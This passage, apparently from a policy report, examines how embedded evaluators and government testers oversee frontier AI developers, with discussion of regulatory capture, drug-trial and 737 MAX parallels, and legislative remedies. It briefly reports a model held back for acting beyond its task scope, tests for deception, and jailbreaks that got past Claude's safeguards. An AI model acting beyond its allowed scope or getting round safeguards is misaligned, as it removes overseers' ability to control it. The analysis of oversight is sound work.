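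If an employee told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning about a model, the interview rules would let Apollo publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it from other evidence. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against an employee's mistaken offhand remark, but it also means that when a true account is undocumented, the public may learn only that information is missing.

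Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve each staff member. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

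Transluce writes its own report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI sees the text first and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI had recently held back its next Astra model because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. If Transluce examined a model like that and OpenAI never released it, the findings would stay private, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still receive them unredacted.

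| | METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| What OpenAI may have removed | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can evaluators tell readers how removals affected the report? | No | Yes | Yes |
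| What the public gets | Broad summary | Two reports | Report on released models only |

METR's new assignment is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assignment is narrower than the survey METR proposed in October. A wider study of monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

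Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer.

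Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

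Evaluators may work with several developers, so a company has reason to fear that they will reveal its secrets to competitors. That risk justifies supervised computers and confidentiality rules. It is a weaker reason to let managers choose whom evaluators interview, because anyone investigating a safety failure will want to hear from the people managers would leave out.

Those people may also be afraid to talk. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected publicly to the new terms. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report and were ostensibly dismissed for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. They may well be angry with OpenAI. Even if the dismissals were justified, current employees are likely to be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

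### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic promises its evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to watch training and speak to staff. The first evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled.

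Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in a lab should have no other significant business with it, a standard Accenture does not meet. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding.

On paper, Accenture gets more access than Transluce but has more to lose by offending its host. Without Accenture's publication terms, it is impossible to judge which arrangement will inform the public more, because a paid evaluator with a firm right to publish could be more useful than an unpaid one whose best evidence is cut in review.

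### Contract terms that protect a test

The owner of a set of test questions decides who else may see them. Epoch's right to test any model limited the harm with FrontierMath, because OpenAI could not suppress a rival's good score. But a rival could not study its own failures in as much detail as OpenAI could. If the evaluator owns the questions, it can offer every developer the same access. For DualChem, the chemistry test by Scale AI and the US government, it is unclear even who holds the private questions.

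Held-out questions are useful only if they exist before the first score appears and there are enough of them. FrontierMath's 50 held-out problems would have revealed only severe distortion. If a model solved 25 per cent of the 250 problems whose solutions its developer had seen, the gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the model solved about 6 or fewer of the 50 held-out problems (12 per cent). The evaluator should also pick the held-out problems at random, because otherwise they may be harder than the rest. It should withhold the problems as well as the solutions, because a developer with good mathematicians can work out the solutions.

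Registered plans could be useful inside companies too. Apollo has already published the four claims it will test, so readers will notice if one is missing from its reports. It could also register in advance what evidence would lead it to reject each claim. METR's search for unexpected failures is harder to plan, because the evaluators need to follow what they find. They could still publish the starting scope and keep a dated record of every change and who asked for it.

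A developer's right to review a draft should cover only confidential facts. Apollo's wording comes close, but someone still has to decide whether a deletion protects a trade secret or the developer's reputation. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is meant to be independent of management but is part of the board of OpenAI's own foundation. An arbiter chosen in advance by both sides, with access to the full text, would be more convincing. A deadline would also help, because a review that lasts until after a launch can be as effective as a deletion.

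The right to publish should include the right to describe what is missing from a report. Apollo and Transluce both have this right, which discourages censorship because a report that lists 20 refused requests is itself bad publicity. The right also needs to continue after the contract ends. The Associated Press pointed out that developers can limit private evaluators' access or drop them. A minimum term, and permission to tell the public why the work stopped, would make it harder for a developer to end an investigation just as it becomes uncomfortable. The developer could still refuse to sign another contract, so evaluators who want to return would still have a reason to soften their reports.

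## Whether joint test design amounts to regulatory capture

Government testers, like private evaluators, usually want to be invited back. The argument that joint testing amounts to regulatory capture starts from that wish and has four premises:

1. Testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models.
2. Developers can withdraw that access.
3. Testers therefore avoid tests and wording that might cost them access.
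4. When a developer helps to design a test, its view of what is dangerous becomes part of the test.

If all four are true, a government test mostly measures what the developer was willing to let the government measure.

### How well the premises hold

Testers depend on developers for access to closed models, and that access can end suddenly, as it did for the UK AI Security Institute in September 2026. However, a White House ban seems to have caused that loss, so it is poor evidence that developers punish critical testers.

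Testers might soften their reports even if no developer threatened them. Suppose an institute expects to test ten more models from one developer, and thinks a harshly worded report would raise the chance of losing access to all ten by 10 percentage points. The harsh wording would then lose the institute one test on average. An official who cares only about public safety might decide that keeping that test is worth softening the wording, and might decide the same way next time.

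The UK institute's record counts against the claim of capture. It published its criticism of GPT-6 Astra three days after reports that it might lose access to OpenAI's new models. The US centre (called CAISSI since autumn 2026) fits that claim better, because it seems to have published no report devoted to a partner's model since December 2024, though this may not be because of the developers.

Some joint tests adopt the developer's view of risk, and others do not. The 2025 work on biological safeguards relied on OpenAI's definition of harm, whereas the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) supplied the definition for the work on the nuclear classifier. The problem seems most likely when the work is meant to repair the developer's own safeguards.

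### Dependence, shared assumptions and control of information

Fear of losing access is only one way a company can influence a tester. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but backs down because firms threaten political or legal retaliation. An AI developer could similarly threaten to withhold its next model. Giving the tester a legal right of access would remove most of that threat.

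Shared assumptions are harder to deal with. Carpenter and Moss use the term "cultural capture" for when a regulator in constant contact with an industry starts to think as the industry does, perhaps without noticing. AI testers have plenty of opportunity for this, since they worked closely with developers on safeguards in 2025. Some also used to work for developers. Transformer names Paul Christiano, the US centre's head of AI safety, who once led model alignment at OpenAI.

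A former employee can be a company's best-informed critic, so a job history is weak evidence of capture. The greater risk is that everyone designing the tests accepts the same assumption without questioning it, such as that a model is dangerous only if it helps an attacker more than a search engine would.

Even a tester who distrusts the company can be misled if the company controls the information, because the tester can't ask for a version of a model they don't know exists. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that capture is more likely in fast-changing industries where companies know much more than regulators. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies for expertise, and those companies have their own interests.

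For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on how industry influences US AI policy, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and information management, which usually meant withholding facts, in nine. Wei and colleagues treat the choice of safety metrics as a form of agenda-setting, so their concern clearly covers joint test design. A former congressional staffer told them that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

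Most interviewees nevertheless did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the US centre signed its first testing agreements, so they are evidence of a general risk but not of what happened in joint tests.

### What would count as proof

The modern theory of capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. His *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that regulation is usually acquired by the industry and "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Companies cannot coerce people as the state can, so they try to use the state's power, above all to keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

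Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". The article has also been criticised for claiming too much, including in ProMarket, which is published by the Chicago research centre named after Stigler.

Stigler's theory of regulatory capture fits AI testing poorly. The institutes cannot coerce anyone, so they have little of what he thought industries wanted. Government testing could still hold back competitors if customers came to expect it and only large developers could get it.

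A closer parallel is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Voluntary testing could do the same for AI developers by making a law seem unnecessary, and OpenAI's support for the US centre could be read that way. But Carpenter and Moss, who quote the letter, warn that it was a prediction by one man with an interest in the matter and does not show how the commission behaved. Similarly, a guess about OpenAI's motives does not show how the US centre behaves.

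Carpenter and Moss define capture as the repeated redirection of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges it should do three things:

- set out a view of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted with that aim, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

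It is not enough that an industry had a motive or benefited.

US policy on publishing test results is probably the best candidate for capture in AI testing. It is reasonable to think the public should know, at least in outline, how well a widely used model's safeguards resist attack. In 2024 the US centre published evidence that jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards, and it has since published nothing comparable on a partner's new model. That change goes against the public interest and probably benefits developers. But White House officials reportedly told the centre in 2026 to stop publishing, and there is no good evidence that developers arranged this, so the allegation fails the third requirement for now. That could change if the unpublished agreements gave developers a veto they had asked for.

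The standard may be too strict. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that even the scholars who proposed it doubt whether any case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but they find the proof incomplete even there. A government deciding now whether to rely on a test cannot wait for that much evidence. Wei and colleagues require only an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By their definition, a tester who innocently absorbed a developer's view of risk could be captured, although someone would still have to show the bad outcome.

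Evidence of attempts at influence is much easier to find. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) studied news articles about major AI events. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can document lobbying and favourable narratives, but it rarely proves that these changed policy.

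Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would. In strong capture, the public would be better served by no regulation or by a complete replacement. In the conclusion to the same book, they write that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common.

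They also distinguish corrosive capture, in which companies weaken oversight instead of using it against competitors. This is the kind to look for in AI testing, where it could mean a low pass mark, a short testing period or an unpublished report.

### The case for cooperation

Supporters of joint testing can point out that the developer knows its system best. A tester who can't tell whether a fault comes from the model or the test software can badly underrate the model, as could have happened with o1's failed tool calls. In some fields, such as nuclear weapons, neither the developer nor the government could write a good test alone.

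These are good reasons to share information, but they do not justify letting a company set the pass mark or approve the wording of the findings, because the institute can get the company's knowledge without giving it either power.

Another reply is that voluntary testing is better than none. It has led to fixes, including some to ChatGPT Agent. Its value depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. If there would have been no testing, even a compromised test is probably worth having, as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee. But if voluntary testing delays a law that would give testers a right of access, the public loses something.

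*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central government regulator would itself invite capture. Developers could try to influence it, and so could teachers, lawyers, media companies and other groups whose work AI threatens. In 2026, political officials, not developers, reportedly stopped the US centre from publishing. This supports a version of the concern, because a tester that is independent of companies can still depend on a government with its own reasons for secrecy.

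The strictest supporters of cooperation would add that it becomes capture only if the company's aims displace the public's. That follows from every definition above, but judging whether it has happened requires evidence that is mostly in the institutes' own files.

| Evidence | Suggests capture | Suggests sound cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts of a test plan | Hard tasks disappear after the developer comments | The developer's comments correct errors or make tasks harder |
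| Results that stay unpublished | Mostly unfavourable | Favourable and unfavourable in similar shares |
| Access after a critical report | Later, shorter or less complete | Unchanged |
| The same test by a team with no need to return | Finds much more | Finds about the same |

The drafts would be the most valuable because they could show what a developer asked for and why, which is usually the missing part of the proof.

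An auditor could check the unpublished results without revealing any of them. Suppose an institute has tested 20 models, found serious weaknesses in 10, and published reports on 8. If it chose the 8 without regard to the findings, on average about 4 would have serious weaknesses, and the chance of only one or none would be about 1 per cent. If the auditor found only one or none, it would have reason to ask how the institute had chosen.

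The US centre's reports on Chinese models would not be a fair comparison, because the US government has a separate political reason to publicise those results.

### Industry-sponsored drug trials

For decades, researchers have measured how company sponsorship affects drug trials. The largest summary is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

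An earlier edition also found that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms, as *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes. The evidence on harms in the 2017 edition was too uncertain to support that finding.

The sponsored trials were no worse than the others by the usual measures of quality. A company can run a careful trial and still compare its drug with a weak alternative, or give the alternative at too low a dose. An AI developer that helps design a test can influence similar choices, such as which tasks the test includes and how much help the model gets. Checking afterwards that the testers followed the plan would not reveal bias in those choices.

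The size of the company's role may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80.1 per cent of those that also had other funders. Companies may be more willing to pay alone for drugs they expect to succeed, so this difference may not be bias. Trials with a publicly available plan for the statistical analysis favoured the sponsor about as often (89.3 per cent) as trials without one (87.7 per cent). Publishing a plan helps readers spot a test that is too easy, but it does not seem to prevent such tests from being designed.

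Drug trials differ most from AI testing in who runs the test. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academics entered the data without involvement by the sponsor or a company it could hire for the work in only one of them. The US and UK institutes generally run their own tests and record their own scores, so a developer has fewer chances to influence the result once testing begins. However, an AI developer can change a model between the test and the release, whereas a drug company usually sells the compound it tested.

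US drug regulation also has a form of joint design that few people would call capture. In a special protocol assessment, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan for an important trial, and the two sides agree in writing on details such as what the trial will mainly measure and how many patients it will include. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days. It can abandon the agreement later if a substantial scientific problem emerges, as it did in 2013 with the company Amarin. Amarin had measured whether its drug lowered certain blood fats, but other trials had raised doubts about whether lowering them would prevent heart attacks.

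A drug company helps design the trial, but the FDA judges the results and can refuse to approve the drug. The AI institutes work with developers on tests but have no power to refuse approval of a model. They could still copy the FDA's use of a written agreement, which would stop either side from changing the pass mark after seeing the scores.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify new aircraft, had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf.

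The US House transportation committee described the arrangement in its final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential "undue pressure".

During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, without key FAA officials knowing. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency.

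This case partly involves deception, which differs from capture because an agency misled by a company has not necessarily come to serve it. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA over MCAS. The committee's report also describes an episode closer to capture, in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against FAA specialists who wanted the 737 MAX's rudder cables better protected from debris from a broken engine.

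Unlike the FAA, the AI institutes have not handed their judgement to a developer's employees, but they also have much less power. Boeing could not sell the aircraft without a certificate, and the FAA grounded it after the second crash, whereas neither institute can delay or recall a model. Depending on how one weighs these differences, either AI testing is less open to capture than aircraft certification, or developers have less to gain from capturing it.

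The cases are most alike in that the system changed during development. The tests of o1 and of GPT-5.5's safeguards also did not fully cover the released product, though there is no sign that OpenAI hid this from the testers. After the crashes, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. A testing agreement could likewise require a developer to report every important change made between the test and the launch.

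### Remedies and the control they move

| Remedy | Control it would move | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access to the model, and so much of the design | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (US) | None directly; more money and a legal basis for the US centre | Passed committee in June; no House vote by mid-September |
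| FRONTIER Act (US) | Part of the interpretation, to outside auditors | Introduced on 23 July; no hearing by mid-September |
| Federally funded research centres as assessors | A second opinion on design | Proposal published in October |
| Private computation | Secrecy of the questions and the model | US research agreement signed in March |

The EU has gone furthest on access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the model complies with the law. The office may also investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including the source code.

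A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, so it can decide how a test result affects a model's release.

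This weakens the dependence argument considerably, because a developer can no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing further access. But the power is designed for models on the European market and is poorly suited to testing before release. The Act also protects confidential business information and does not guarantee a public report on each evaluation. The AI Office may still need the developer to explain the system, and European law cannot remove US export controls.

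The American bills are less certain. Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the US centre in law. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call, and the vote was unanimous, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or ignore, but funding of $20 million a year would not give it the right to see models or publish results.

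Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million a year, ten times its current appropriation. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. Transformer's sources instead describe a House rule that prevented an increase above $20 million. Both reasons may have played a part. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the centre could use more resources to recruit people who would earn more in industry. Staffing affects capture as well as competence, because a tester with more of its own experts has less need to rely on what developers tell it.

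The bill would also commission a study on whether to move the centre out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. A move to a security agency might reduce commercial influence but increase secrecy.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June, proposed larger changes. It would give the centre $100 million a year and require large developers to report serious safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The centre would also license private auditors. Developers would have to use one but, Transformer notes, would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

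The two sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026) describes its audits and public transparency reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, although Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, so it might remove some oversight while adding more.

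Much would depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. If a developer can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, licensing will do little to reduce auditors' dependence on developers. The licensing body could instead assign auditors and collect the fees itself.

Any bill that does not pass by the end of this Congress in early January has to start again. Democrats will then control the House. Zoe Lofgren is likely to become chair of the Science Committee (Los Angeles Times, *These California lawmakers are positioned to reshape Washington's climate agenda*, 2026). She told the committee that she would have supported the $100 million amendment. The FRONTIER Act falls under the Energy and Commerce Committee, which Keith expects Frank Pallone to lead (*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). Lofgren's support makes extra funding for the centre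 more likely, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

The proposal to have federally funded research centres check the government's classified tests could help somewhat without a new law. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using MIT Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres would still rely on the developers for information about the models and might share the security agencies' assumptions.

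Private computation addresses the narrower problem of running a test when the government wants to keep its questions secret and the developer wants to keep its model secret. In March 2026 the US centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this situation. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the aim is to test AI systems while keeping the data, the model or the questions confidential.

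One way to do this is to run the test inside a sealed part of a computer. The government loads encrypted questions and the developer loads an encrypted model. A program that both sides have inspected puts the questions to the model, and only the agreed output, such as a score, leaves the sealed part. The government could then reuse its questions on next year's models without worrying that developers had trained on them. If the sealed system also recorded a digital fingerprint of the model, the government could later check whether the developer had released the same version.

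NIST's announcement contains no results, and some tests would be hard to run this way. For example, an agent attacking a simulated network needs many tools and a long time, and testers have to read its steps to understand what it did. The developer would still have to agree to load the model.
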